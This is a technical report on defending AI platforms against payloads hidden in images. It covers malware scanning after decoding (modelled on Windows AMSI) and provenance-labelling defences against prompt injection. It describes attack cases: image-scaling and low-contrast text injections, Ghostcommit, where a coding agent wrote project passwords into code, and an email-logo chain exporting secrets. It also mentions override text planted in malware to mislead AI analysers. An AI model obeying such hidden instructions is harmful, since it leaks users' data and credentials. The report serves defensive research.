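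The EU AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to add machine-detectable marks to synthetic images. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date, and since late 2025 EU institutions have worked on a short extension for systems already on the market. The marking duty does not directly require platforms to preserve marks in images that users upload, but a cleaner that deletes them makes the marking less useful. A company that cleans its own generated images could also remove the mark it has to provide.

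### What companies publish about scanning

Advice for websites that accept uploads is older than generative AI. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose guidance many web developers follow, recommends accepting only the file types a service needs, limiting file size, renaming each file and scanning it with antivirus software. It also recommends rewriting images to destroy malicious content. Rewriting helps against code in metadata, but it does not remove words in the picture that a person or a model can read.

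AI companies disclose little about whether they check or clean images before processing them. OpenAI publishes size limits for ChatGPT uploads, including 20 MB per image, and explains how long it keeps files, but its FAQ does not mention malware scanning. On most plans, ChatGPT extracts the text of an uploaded document and discards any pictures inside it, so a payload in one of those pictures would not reach the model that way, though this is a product limitation, not a security measure.

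Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* also covers formats and limits without mentioning malware. Google is more open about its other products. It automatically scans files uploaded to Google Chat for viruses and blocks downloads if it finds malware. Google Drive also scans files, although an October 2024 version of Google's help page gave a limit of 100 MB and said that some file types cannot be scanned. Google may well scan Gemini uploads without announcing it, as may OpenAI for ChatGPT, but neither has published a commitment to do so that customers can rely on.

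Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building AI agents, checks content when a user submits it and again before the agent replies. Microsoft's *Allow file input from users* describes these checks as moderation for harmful, offensive or malicious content, which differs from an antivirus scan of the file.

#### Screening services

Model Armor shows how screening prompts differs from scanning files. It can check an image's visual content, and any text that appears in it, for harmful material, attempts to manipulate the model and sensitive data such as credit card numbers. It does not decode text in Base64, hexadecimal or similar encodings, so it would miss an instruction encoded that way.

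The published limits are tight for a busy platform:

- The service accepts JPEG, PNG and BMP images of up to 4 MB, whereas ChatGPT accepts images five times that size.
- It does not screen a picture that arrives in the same request as text, which is how many users ask about a photo.
- It screens images only in its US and EU multi-region locations. Elsewhere, the response marks the check as a failure, and a developer who overlooks this may treat an unscreened image as safe.
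- Images need a direct call to the service. According to Google Cloud, the ready-made connections to its other products check only text, except one that also checks documents.

Google Cloud's descriptions also differ on malware. Its product page, *Model Armor*, advertises detection of malicious files in prompts and responses, but the filters in the technical documentation include one for malicious web addresses and none for malicious files. A developer who needs a virus scan should test whether Model Armor provides one or use a separate product.

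#### Scanning in cloud storage

Developers who build their own AI applications can choose a storage service with documented malware scanning. Microsoft can scan files in its Azure cloud storage with the same antivirus engine as Microsoft Defender, either when someone uploads or changes a file or on request. It recommends the upload scan for websites that receive files from the public. If a developer also saves files from an AI sandbox to the same storage, the upload scan would check those too. Amazon's equivalent has accepted files of up to 100 GB since September 2025, which is far larger than ordinary images.

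These services look for known malware, so they have the same difficulty as other file scanners with text inside images. Developers can improve detection by saving the extracted metadata and trailing data as separate files for the service to scan.

Volume also limits scanning. Azure charges for each gigabyte it scans, and Microsoft's *Configure malware scanning and sensitive data detection* gives a default cap of 10,000 GB a month for each storage account, enough for about two million 5 MB images. Once an account reaches the cap, scanning pauses until the next month, so a platform that saved a million such images a day to one account would have no scans from the third day of the month unless it raised the cap.

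## Scanning again after decoding

An encoded payload does nothing until a program or model decodes it into readable text or a working file. A platform can scan the result at that point, as well as the image at upload. The scanner then does not have to guess which decoder to apply or imitate every program that might open the file, because it receives the content already decoded.

On an AI platform, decoded content can appear in files that code writes in the sandbox, in text that a tool returns to the model, in the model's output, and in files offered for download. Windows has scanned scripts at a comparable point since 2015, and the results are the best available guide to how well such scanning works.

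### Why Windows scans scripts after decoding

A script is a program stored as text, which another program, the script engine, reads and runs. Microsoft (2015) explained that antivirus products had concentrated on files and struggled with scripts, because malware authors can easily disguise the text. Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware* gives an example in PowerShell, the command language built into Windows. When antivirus makers write a signature for a suspicious phrase, malware authors split the phrase into pieces that the script joins when it runs. The makers update their products to join the pieces, and the malware authors switch to Base64. Once the products decode Base64 too, the malware authors scramble the bytes with simple arithmetic. At that stage most products stop decoding and look for signs of scrambling, which also appear in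 some harmless scripts.

However many layers an author adds, the engine needs plain code in the end. Microsoft therefore built the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) into Windows 10. It works in four steps:

1. The script engine has decoded a piece of script and is ready to run it.
2. The engine passes the plain text to AMSI and waits.
3. AMSI hands the text to the antivirus product on the computer.
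4. The product returns a verdict, and the engine runs the script or refuses.

AMSI can scan text that never exists as a file. Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2019), in *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings*, give the example of a command that runs whatever a variable contains. A log of commands records only the variable's name, whereas AMSI sends the variable's contents to be scanned. Any program can request a scan, and any security product can perform it, as text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024) notes.

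In 2018 Microsoft extended the idea to macros in Office documents, with a change that matters for AI platforms. Office logs the calls a macro makes to Windows, including the values it passes, rather than relying on the macro's text. When the macro is about to do something risky, such as starting a program, Office pauses it and sends the log to the antivirus product. If the product reports malware, Office stops the macro and closes the session. Windows needs the real values to carry out a call, so a file name that the macro assembles from six fragments appears in the log as one name.

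### What AMSI's record shows

Hendler and colleagues measured AMSI traffic inside one antivirus vendor's organisation. In one week, AMSI made 373.6 million scan requests, or about 620 a second. That was more than twice the number of PowerShell command lines logged that week. More than 8% of the requests contained at least 16,000 characters, compared with fewer than 0.0008% of the command lines. AMSI therefore gave the antivirus product far more code to examine than the command lines alone would have.

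Detectors can miss malicious code even after it is decoded. The team's best detector caught nearly 90% of the malicious code with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At that rate, scanning every request in that week separately would produce about 370,000 false alarms, although many requests probably repeated the same scripts.

Coverage depends on which code the script engine sends to the antivirus. PowerShell sends blocks of script but not the result of every step inside them. *PowerPeeler* (2024) tested disguised versions of a script that Microsoft Defender already recognised. Defender let all of them run in ordinary PowerShell, but blocked them all when it also received the intermediate results. Because the test used only one original script, it shows that the gap exists but not how often attackers benefit from it.

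Attackers responded by moving to places that AMSI did not cover. After Office began scanning modern macros, the groups behind the Trickbot, Zloader and Ursnif malware switched to Excel 4.0 macros, an older macro language from 1992. These groups make money from malware and would probably not have switched if the scanning had not hurt them. Microsoft then extended AMSI to Excel 4.0 macros. One Zloader document used long loops to decode further macros, which made it hard to study by hand, but running it produced up to three logs with the decoded commands in plain text. An AI platform that scanned only some of its decode steps should expect attackers to move to the others.

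Some scripts try to switch AMSI off from inside the program that calls it. Hendler and colleagues found such attempts in their data and noted that several antivirus products detect them. Office also skips the scan by default for some documents, including those with macros signed by a trusted publisher, so an attacker with a stolen signing key could get a malicious macro past AMSI.

Governments and vendors still treat the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) as an important protection. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's server software for sharing documents. Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) told customers to turn AMSI on and, where possible, to scan the full content of web requests. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Guidance on Exploitation of SharePoint Vulnerabilities* (2025) advised organisations to disconnect public-facing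 servers that could not use AMSI.

### Moving the design to an AI platform

A platform cannot simply turn on AMSI in its sandbox. AMSI is part of Windows, and the sandbox in Noever and McKee's test ran Linux. According to Microsoft, AMSI also does not support Python, which models usually use for their sandbox code. The platform would have to build its own calls to a scanner.

Those calls should come from outside the sandbox, because a user can ask the model for a program that disables a check running inside the sandbox, much as malicious scripts try to disable AMSI. The table shows one possible design.

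| Decode step | What calls the scanner | Data sent | On a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code writes a file in the sandbox | The service that manages the sandbox | The whole file, its hash and the hash of the upload | Lock the file and return an error to the program |
| A tool returns text | The software that passes messages between model and tools | Everything the tool printed, as a text file | Withhold the text and give the model a fixed notice |
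| The model writes a reply | The service that delivers replies | The reply, with each block of code as a separate file | Hold back the matching part |
| The platform offers a download | The download service | The exact bytes the user would receive | Refuse the download and alert security staff |

Suppose a photo file has a compressed copy of a known malicious program after the image data, and a user asks the model to unpack it. The upload scan finds no match because compression has changed the program's bytes. The model's code then writes the unpacked program to a new file, and the sandbox service sends a copy to the scanner. The program's first bytes are now at the start of the file, so the scanner identifies the file type correctly and applies the right signatures. The same change of position may explain why a few more products flagged the text that GPT-4o extracted for Noever and McKee.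 The service locks the file and records the hashes of the program and the photo, so security staff can search for other uploads of the photo that the first scan missed.

When a scanner blocks text in a tool result, the notice that replaces it should not quote the payload, or the model would receive it anyway. Platforms usually display a reply while the model is still generating it, so scanning the finished reply is too late. They could show ordinary sentences immediately and hold each block of code until the scanner has checked it. Platforms should also keep a record of where text came from even if it passes the scan, since it may still contain an instruction.

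The designers also have to decide what happens when the scanner is slow. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which checks with an external security system before an agent acts, gives that system one second to respond. If no answer arrives, the agent proceeds as if it had approval, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2025). This keeps agents working during an outage, but anyone who can delay the answer can get past the check. The platform can be stricter with downloads, because waiting a few more seconds for a file is only a minor inconvenience.

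Some people extract malware because their job is to analyse it. A platform could let verified security teams work with blocked files in an isolated workspace, but attackers could exploit each exemption, as they can with Office's trusted documents.

### Where the second scan fails

#### The model decodes the text itself

A model can read some encodings without running code. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash 87 texts that contained Base64 messages. Each model recovered 86 or 87 of the messages. With hexadecimal, each recovered 53 to 55 of 56. The researchers had told the models which encoding to expect, so the results do not show how often a model decodes a stray string on its own initiative.

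On a platform, a tool could print a Base64 comment from an image and the model could decode it directly, so the decoded text would never exist as a file or a tool result. The scanner could find that text only if the model repeated it in its output. If the model acted on the text without repeating it, only the action would be left to check.

Some models can also read encodings that no ordinary scanner would try. In one part of the study, each word stood for a 0 or a 1 depending on whether its length was even or odd. Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 of 158 such messages, GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. A scanner's list of decoders could therefore be adequate for one model but not for another.

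The platform can reduce the problem by decoding common formats such as Base64 in tool results before the model receives them, with the same depth limits as for uploads. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related filter for documents entering an AI service. Organisations plant invisible identifiers in sensitive files, and the service checks for them before the model reads the text. The filter recovered every identifier after ordinary handling and cleaning, and the best version recovered 97% after deliberate attempts to remove them. It works because the defender chose the encoding, an advantage the platform lacks when an attacker invents a new one.

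Another option is to have the model use a decoding tool, whose output the platform can scan. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026), a test of how well models extract evidence from malicious scripts, includes such tools and instructs the model to use them because "guessed decodings are not acceptable". When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases and the changed one in only four, probably because it was completing a familiar phrase instead of reading each character. An investigator who relied on a model's own decoding could therefore get the wrong web address. However, the model may not follow the instruction, so a platform cannot assume it will always use the tool.

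#### The content arrives in pieces

A program can extract a payload in several parts, none of which matches a signature. AMSI sessions, described in Microsoft's *Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI)*, let an antivirus product link separate scan requests and assess the fragments together. An AI platform could similarly group all the files and tool results from one conversation.

Trying the pieces in every order is impractical, since ten pieces have more than 3.6 million possible orders. It is easier to scan the result after code in the sandbox joins them, because a split program cannot run until then. This fails if the code joins the pieces in memory and uses them there without writing a file. To catch that, the platform would need a log of what the sandbox code does, like the one Office keeps for macros. The pieces can also appear days or weeks apart in a long-lived sandbox, so a scanner that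 deleted its records of each conversation after an hour would not connect them.

#### No signature exists

Decoding a payload helps only if the scanner then recognises it. In *AgentTrap*, Zhuang, Xing and colleagues (2026) uploaded 91 malicious skills to VirusTotal, and none of the antivirus products there flagged any of them. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to extend an AI agent. Many of the attacks used ordinary instructions and scripts to send data to the wrong place or change a setting.

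The zero result somewhat overstates the products' weakness. The team built 81 of the packages itself and replaced dangerous web addresses with harmless ones, so the products had few known files or addresses to match. Antivirus products would more easily recognise malware already in wide use. But a signature scanner may do no better on a newly written payload after decoding than at upload.

### Language models as analysers of files

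A language model can examine an unfamiliar file by reading its code and describing what the code would do. VirusTotal's Code Insight service does this, and in September 2025 it added support for SVG images, which can contain scripts. VirusTotal's *Uncovering a Colombian Malware Campaign with AI Code Analysis* (2025) reports that one of the first SVG files submitted afterwards had no antivirus detections. Code Insight found that opening the file ran a script, which decoded a fake web page of the Colombian justice system and showed a progress bar while it decoded a malicious ZIP archive and started its download. VirusTotal's staff confirmed this by opening the file in an isolated environment.

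They then searched for SVG files whose Code Insight reports mentioned "Colombian" and found 44. No antivirus product had flagged any of them. The attackers had varied the code and padded it with useless functions but left the same Spanish comments in every file. A simple signature for those comments matched 523 files from the previous year. The earliest, from 14 August 2025, also had no detections when first submitted.

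The model's description thus led the staff to a signature that ordinary scanners could use, which is probably the most valuable part of the result. The search could return only files that Code Insight had already described, so the 44 files do not measure its accuracy. VirusTotal received 140,803 new SVG files in the 30 days before the report, of which 1,442 were flagged by at least one antivirus product. The report does not say how many of the rest Code Insight wrongly flagged or missed. In one example, 3 of 63 antivirus products had flagged an old Flash game that Code Insight described as harmless.

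A model can write an SVG file in the sandbox and offer it for download, so an AI platform should check SVG downloads even if it does not accept SVG uploads.

Later studies measured both detections and false alarms. Zhuang and colleagues compared several ways of scanning their 91 malicious and 50 harmless packages:

| Scanner | Malicious packages flagged | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
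| VirusTotal | 0 of 91 | 0 of 50 |
| Cisco's pattern rules | 26 of 91 | 5 of 50 |
| MalBench with a language model | 44 of 91 | 3 of 50 |
| SkillScan with a language model | 50 of 91 | 4 of 50 |
| The team's own language model check | 80 of 91 | 2 of 50 |

The last check used GPT-5.4 mini with a prompt based on known attacks on agents and the team's analysis of likely ones. The same team wrote most of the malicious packages, which may have made them easier for the check to detect. The check raised two false alarms in 50 packages, but this sample is too small to give a precise rate, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 10%.

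Reading every file in full with a language model is slow and expensive. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by first checking files against 530 patterns. The model then reads only the text around each match, and files with no match skip it. In a test on 1,650 skill files, about 150 of them malicious, SkillGate caught 77% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, or about 17 files. The main cause of these false alarms was Base64 text in documentation. Harmless image metadata can also contain encoded data, so scanning images could cause similar false alarms.

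The model also misses any malicious file that matches none of the filter's patterns, because the filter never passes that file on. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who had not studied the rules, but one who had could try to make a file that matches none of them.

A scan took 0.8 seconds on average, but about 2.2 seconds for the one-third of files that went to the model. Under Copilot Studio's one-second limit, most of those files would go through before the scan finished. A platform could run the pattern filter on everything immediately and use the model for downloads and other steps that can wait.

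Malware authors now put text in their files to mislead or stop AI analysis, according to *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) and Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. Fetterman found that the most effective of these techniques changed the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, so a model's verdict of "harmless" should not cancel an alert from another scanner.

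### What has been tested on AI platforms

Microsoft has put the closest equivalents to AMSI into use, but they look for attempts to manipulate an agent, not for malware that code has just unpacked. Before an agent in Copilot Studio uses a tool, the platform sends the security system the agent's plan, the conversation so far and the data the tool would receive. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if Defender finds the request suspicious, it blocks the tool, notifies the user and raises an alert. As with AMSI, customers can choose which product does the check, and Microsoft lists Defender, other companies' products and systems that customers build themselves as options. The three attack scenarios in Microsoft (2026) show how the check works but not how often it succeeds.

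A newer feature of Microsoft Defender protects agents on users' own computers. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, two programs in which a model writes and runs code, can call an outside program at fixed points in their work. Defender uses these calls to scan the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. Administrators can block threats or only log them, and Microsoft recommends starting with logging only. The feature was still in preview in June 2026 and covered only a narrow range of agents, according to Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*.

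| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Checking tool calls before they run | In use in Copilot Studio, in preview for two coding agents |
| Checking text that tools return | In preview for the same two agents; SkillGate tested on a benchmark of skill files |
| Decoding hidden text before a model reads it | Tested in a simulated pipeline, with markers the defenders had planted |
| Scanning files that code writes in the sandbox | Proposed, with no published test on a hosted AI platform |
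| Scanning model output for decoded malware | Proposed, with no published test on a hosted AI platform |
| Scanning files before download | Proposed, with no published test on a hosted AI platform |

A platform may already scan sandbox files or downloads without announcing it. Its operator could test these scans with a private test string, as for the upload scan. The operator would hide an encoded copy in an image, ask the model to decode it and check which scans raised an alert. Microsoft provides a harmless test sample for AMSI, and its guide shows Defender detecting the sample inside a scrambled script typed at the command line, with no file to scan.

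## When the hidden text is an instruction to the model

Scanning after decoding does little against a payload that is an instruction. A request to forward some invoices is ordinary English, and a manager could have good reasons to send the same one to an assistant. The hidden request causes harm only if a model follows it and has the tools to carry it out.

### Why signatures do not fit

An attacker who wants an agent to forward invoices can phrase the request politely, present it as company policy, or write it in Finnish, and a signature for one version will not match the others. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises against filters that block known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

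The title compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model instead receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and recommends fixed limits on what the system can do. A developer should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use, and ask whether the worst result would be acceptable.

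### Images that carried instructions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have demonstrated several such attacks with images. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes pictures in which text appears only after the platform shrinks them. The user sees the full-size picture, while the model receives the smaller one containing the instruction. In one demonstration, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, sent a user's calendar data to another email address. It did not ask first because the connected automation service approved every tool call by default. The attack also worked on Gemini's web interface and on Google Assistant.

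Two months later, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, described a similar problem in Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. When a user took a screenshot of a page and asked about it, the assistant followed instructions written in almost the same colour as their background.

Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured how often such text works. They placed instructions in ordinary photos and tested whether GPT-4-turbo, already an old model, would print a set phrase instead of describing the picture. With large, bright text, 12 wordings succeeded in 73% to 100% of trials. The attack succeeded in up to 64% of trials with the best method of concealing the text, and it never worked at the smallest text size. Text that is hard for people to see is often hard for the model to read too. Printing a phrase is harmless,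 so the test does not measure how often a model would take a damaging action.

The most recent case, Ghostcommit, targeted agents that write software. According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), an academic team added a PNG image containing instructions to a software project, along with a file telling agents to follow them. An agent that later worked on an unrelated task read the project's passwords and wrote them into the code in disguised form. Claude Sonnet did this in two coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity. A third tool, Claude Code, refused with every model the team tried, including Sonnet, so the software around the model mattered more than the model.

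In all of these cases the words were in the picture itself, so removing the metadata would not have stopped them.

### An instruction in an email logo

*Agentic AI Defense* covers the other route, in which a tool extracts the text from the file. In it, Yocam and colleagues built a system of several agents that summarises a user's inbox. The agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and other software. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services.

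The attacker can only send an email, and the victim does not have to click anything. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker sends a business email with a payload in the signature logo.
2. The summariser passes the logo to a worker agent.
3. The worker calls a tool that extracts the hidden text.
4. The worker passes the text to the coordinating agent, along with its other results.
5. The coordinating agent follows the text and calls a tool that exports saved secrets.

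The attack depends on the third step. Yocam and colleagues argue that this step is realistic for metadata, because many agents send images to tools that read metadata. The two versions that hide the payload in the pixels need a matching decoder, and the researchers do not suggest that ordinary summarisers have one. They included these versions to test the defence.

Other defences already attach an "untrusted" label to text that tools return. Yocam and colleagues found that the defence closest to theirs adds its labels when a tool returns text and does not consider images. Their own defence adds the label when a tool decodes something, and it does not try to judge whether the text is malicious.

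### How the defence works

All tool calls pass through a layer of ordinary software that the agents cannot change. The operator gives this layer two lists of tools. *D* contains those that decode hidden or encoded content, such as metadata readers, Base64 decoders and text recognition. *C* contains the critical tools, which can do damage, such as by sending email, writing files or making payments.

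The first algorithm runs whenever a tool returns a result:

1. The layer records which tool ran and which earlier results it used as inputs.
2. It labels the new result. For a result *r* from tool *t*, the rule is: label(*r*) = untrusted if *t* is in *D* or any input of *r* is untrusted; otherwise label(*r*) = trusted.
3. It signs the record with a secret key *k*: signature = HMAC(*k*; text, tool, label, origin, inputs). An HMAC is a short code that only someone with the key can compute, so if an agent changes the label, the code no longer matches.
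4. It stores the record in a ledger that the agents cannot edit. If the label is untrusted, it also adds the record to taint(*c*), the set of untrusted results that have entered the current context *c*. A context is roughly one agent's working session.
5. It gives the agent an identifier for the record.

The second algorithm runs when an agent tries to use a tool. If the tool is not in *C*, the layer allows the call. Otherwise it looks up the identifiers that the agent supplied and collects *S*, the set of those records and everything they depend on. It allows the call only if both conditions hold:

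- Every record in *S* has a valid signature, known inputs and a trusted label.
- Every record in taint(*c*) is also in promoted(*c*), the set of results that an authorised person or policy has cleared.

The second condition covers influence that does not appear in the call. Suppose the worker extracts an instruction from a logo, and the layer stores it as an untrusted record, *r*₁. The agent then reads a configuration file, which produces a trusted record, *r*₂. The agent obeys the instruction and calls the export tool, but supplies only *r*₂. The call meets the first condition because *r*₂ is genuine and trusted, but it fails the second because *r*₁ is in taint(*c*) and nobody has cleared it, so the layer blocks the call.

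When one agent messages another through the layer, the taint goes with the message, so the second agent cannot make a critical call on the first one's behalf.

### Results on 24 payloads

Yocam and colleagues combined three hiding methods with eight ways of writing the instruction, some of them disguised, to make 24 payloads. They compared five configurations:

| Defence | Payloads that caused a leak |
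|---|---|
| None | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| Keyword scanner | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Parser using regular expressions (text patterns) | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Simple labelling, without signatures or a ledger | 0 of 24 (0%) |
| Full defence | 0 of 24 (0%) |

Simple labelling also scored 0%, so the signature and the ledger made no difference against these payloads. They matter when an agent is compromised. To test this, the researchers switched off one part of the defence at a time and tried three attacks. The first was the ordinary attack, and in the second, the agent supplied a genuine trusted record unrelated to the instruction. In the third, an agent forged a trusted label and sent it to a checker on another system, which had no access to the ledger.

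| Part switched off | Ordinary attack | Unrelated trusted record | Forged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Labelling of decoded text | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Signature | Blocked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Ledger and context record | Blocked | Leaked | Blocked |
| Check before critical calls | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

The defence is fast, since signing a record and checking the signature together take about 17 microseconds, or 0.16% of the 11 milliseconds a typical decoding call takes. The full check also goes through every record the call depends on, so it slows down as the chain grows. It took about 0.07 milliseconds for 10 records, 0.7 for 100 and 6.6 for 1,000.

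The researchers also tried three legitimate tasks that needed a critical tool. Two succeeded, but the defence blocked the third, an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image, because text recognition is in *D*. After an authorised step cleared the invoice number, all three tasks succeeded, and the defence still blocked an attack through the same decoder. This shows that clearance can work, but three tasks are too few to estimate a success rate. Even with three successes out of three, the true rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

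### Why the defence scored 0%

The 0% follows from the design. The check does not read the instruction, so neither the wording nor the hiding method can change the outcome. Another thousand payloads of the same kind would also have scored 0%, as long as four conditions held:

- The key stays inside the layer.
- Every decoding tool is in *D*.
- Every critical call passes through the layer.
- The layer records everything that enters each context.

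Yocam and colleagues state these conditions and outline a proof. If decoded text influences a critical call, its record must be either among the call's inputs, where the agent would have to forge a signature to hide it, or only in the context, where the second condition blocks the call. The remaining possibility is that the layer never labelled the text because the decoding tool was missing from *D*. When the researchers left one decoder off the list, the attack succeeded.

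The two scanners' 62.5% miss rate depends on which payloads the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how many real attacks a scanner would miss. Both scanners caught the same three ways of writing the instruction and missed the other five of the eight, whichever hiding method was used. The researchers had designed these variations to defeat scanners that look for words. They acknowledge that both scanners were simple and that the comparison lacks a modern trained detector.

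A better detector might have caught most of the 24, but an attacker who can study it would probably find a way past it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which attackers adapted to 12 published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Google's Model Armor was among the defences they beat.

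The 100% figure without a defence also needs to be read with caution, because the agents ran on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model that would be unlikely to obey all 24 instructions, many of them disguised. The test system probably made the critical call whenever decoded text got past the defence. In a different test, by Narisetty and colleagues, a larger model from the same family followed injected instructions 25.8% of the time on average, and never did so in a set of office tasks, although it had received the instructions.

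Stronger models resist these attacks more often, but an attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Attacks on it in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A rule that does not depend on the model's judgement gives the same result on every attempt.

### Gaps on a platform that runs code

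The four conditions are harder to meet on a general AI platform than in the test system. One reason is that a model can write its own decoding program, as GPT-4o did for Noever and McKee, so the operator would have to include the whole code tool in *D*, the list of decoding tools. Everything that any program printed would then be untrusted, including the total of a spreadsheet column.

The labelling rule also treats output from other tools as safe. A tool that reads the body of an email does not decode anything, so under the published rule its output is trusted unless the operator adds the tool to *D*. An attacker could then put the instruction in the email body instead of the logo.

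In the image cases of 2025 and 2026, there may be no tool call to label, because the model reads the words directly from the image. A platform could instead add each outside image to taint(*c*) when the model receives it. This would cover text that appears only after resizing, since the label does not depend on what is visible in the image. It would also cover a model that decodes Base64 without a tool.

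Text can also leave the layer and return later, for example through a search index. The published design keeps its ledger in memory, so the platform would have to store the label with the indexed text. Yocam and colleagues also exclude the case where an agent paraphrases an instruction and sends it through a channel the layer does not control.

### What blocking costs

Labelling all outside content as untrusted would close most of these gaps, but it would also block more legitimate work. The labels spread from one result to the next and never disappear by themselves, a problem known as label creep. For example, if a user uploaded a holiday photo and a program printed its metadata, the agent could not send an email in that session until someone cleared the result.

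Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by simulating thousands of tasks without a language model. They varied how many agents shared the work, how the agents were connected, and which agents had the sensitive tools. Labels spread less when agents could communicate directly, because fewer intermediate agents received the labelled data. They also spread less when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. No arrangement prevented label creep, and the researchers conclude that such systems need a safe way to remove labels.

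The simplest way to clear a result is to have a person approve it, and Trail of Bits similarly recommends that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. But people who receive many requests start to approve them without reading, and an attacker can word the request to look routine. The Yocam defence also labels a tool's whole result, so it cannot mark only part of it as trusted. If text recognition returns an invoice number and a hidden instruction together, the algorithm as written removes the whole record from the context check once it is cleared, so the instruction could influence the next critical call. A safer tool would return only the invoice number, in a strict format, and keep the rest of the text away from the agent.

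Software can also remove some labels automatically. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a result and drops the labels of the others. In a test with the Qwen3-8B model, it removed half of the label creep. None of 34 attack calls got through, but with so few calls the true share could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. It also had misses in 3.9% of runs, so this method makes the system more useful but reintroduces the kind of error that fixed rules avoid.

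Some blocking designs impair the agent much more than others. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. It cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks instead of 45.2%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The same paper cites a smaller loss for CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich that tracks where data came from. An agent using it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without a defence, and no attack covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

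Unlike the Yocam defence, Progent did not reduce successful attacks to zero. It uses a language model to write and update its rules, and it does not track where data came from. Narisetty and colleagues used a weak agent and only one adapted attack, which may have been a poor one, so their test is modest evidence that this type of defence withstands a determined attacker.

### What detection adds

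Blocking a call stops one action, but the attacker can try again. If nobody investigates, the same logo may reach hundreds of other employees, some of whom use agents without this protection. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to get an instruction right, so a series of failed calls can reveal an attack early.

Blocking critical tool calls also does not prevent harm that comes through the model's reply. Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden instruction can still distort the summary the user reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that used text hidden in the email, not in an image. The instruction could make an AI assistant present the email as genuine or urgent, so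 that the recipient would open it. The assistant would not have to call any critical tool, so a defence that checks only those calls would not stop the attack. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It recommends removing hidden text before the model receives it, looking for language that tries to override instructions, and monitoring for repeated attempts.

The keyword scanner caught 9 of the 24 payloads, so it is a poor way to prevent the attack, but it could still help investigators discover it. If an attacker sent ten emails with payloads picked at random from those 24, the scanner would have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.625^10) of catching at least one, but less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching all ten. The scanner is useful for discovery only if the payloads vary, because an attacker who always used one of the five variations it missed would never trigger it.

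Harmless documents can also trigger a block, as the invoice showed, and if security staff received an alert for every blocked call, most alerts would concern ordinary documents. A platform could run a detector on the decoded text behind each blocked call and send staff the most suspicious cases first. The detector's mistakes would affect only the order in which staff review cases, because the layer has already stopped the action.

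Provenance records can also help investigators work out afterwards what caused an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes NeuroTaint, which analyses the logs of finished tasks and does not block anything. In a test of 400 scenarios, it missed 13 cases in which untrusted content had spread and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, a system designed to block actions using labels, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms in the same test. Ten of NeuroTaint's misses involved content that had been reworded or had passed between sessions or agents. NeuroTaint's 7% error rate is tolerable for helping a person decide which log to read first, but it would be a serious weakness in a system that had to stop every attack.

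For an image attack, the log should link the original file's hash to the decoded text, the tool that produced that text and the call the layer blocked. Staff could then remove the same logo from other mailboxes before another agent decodes it.
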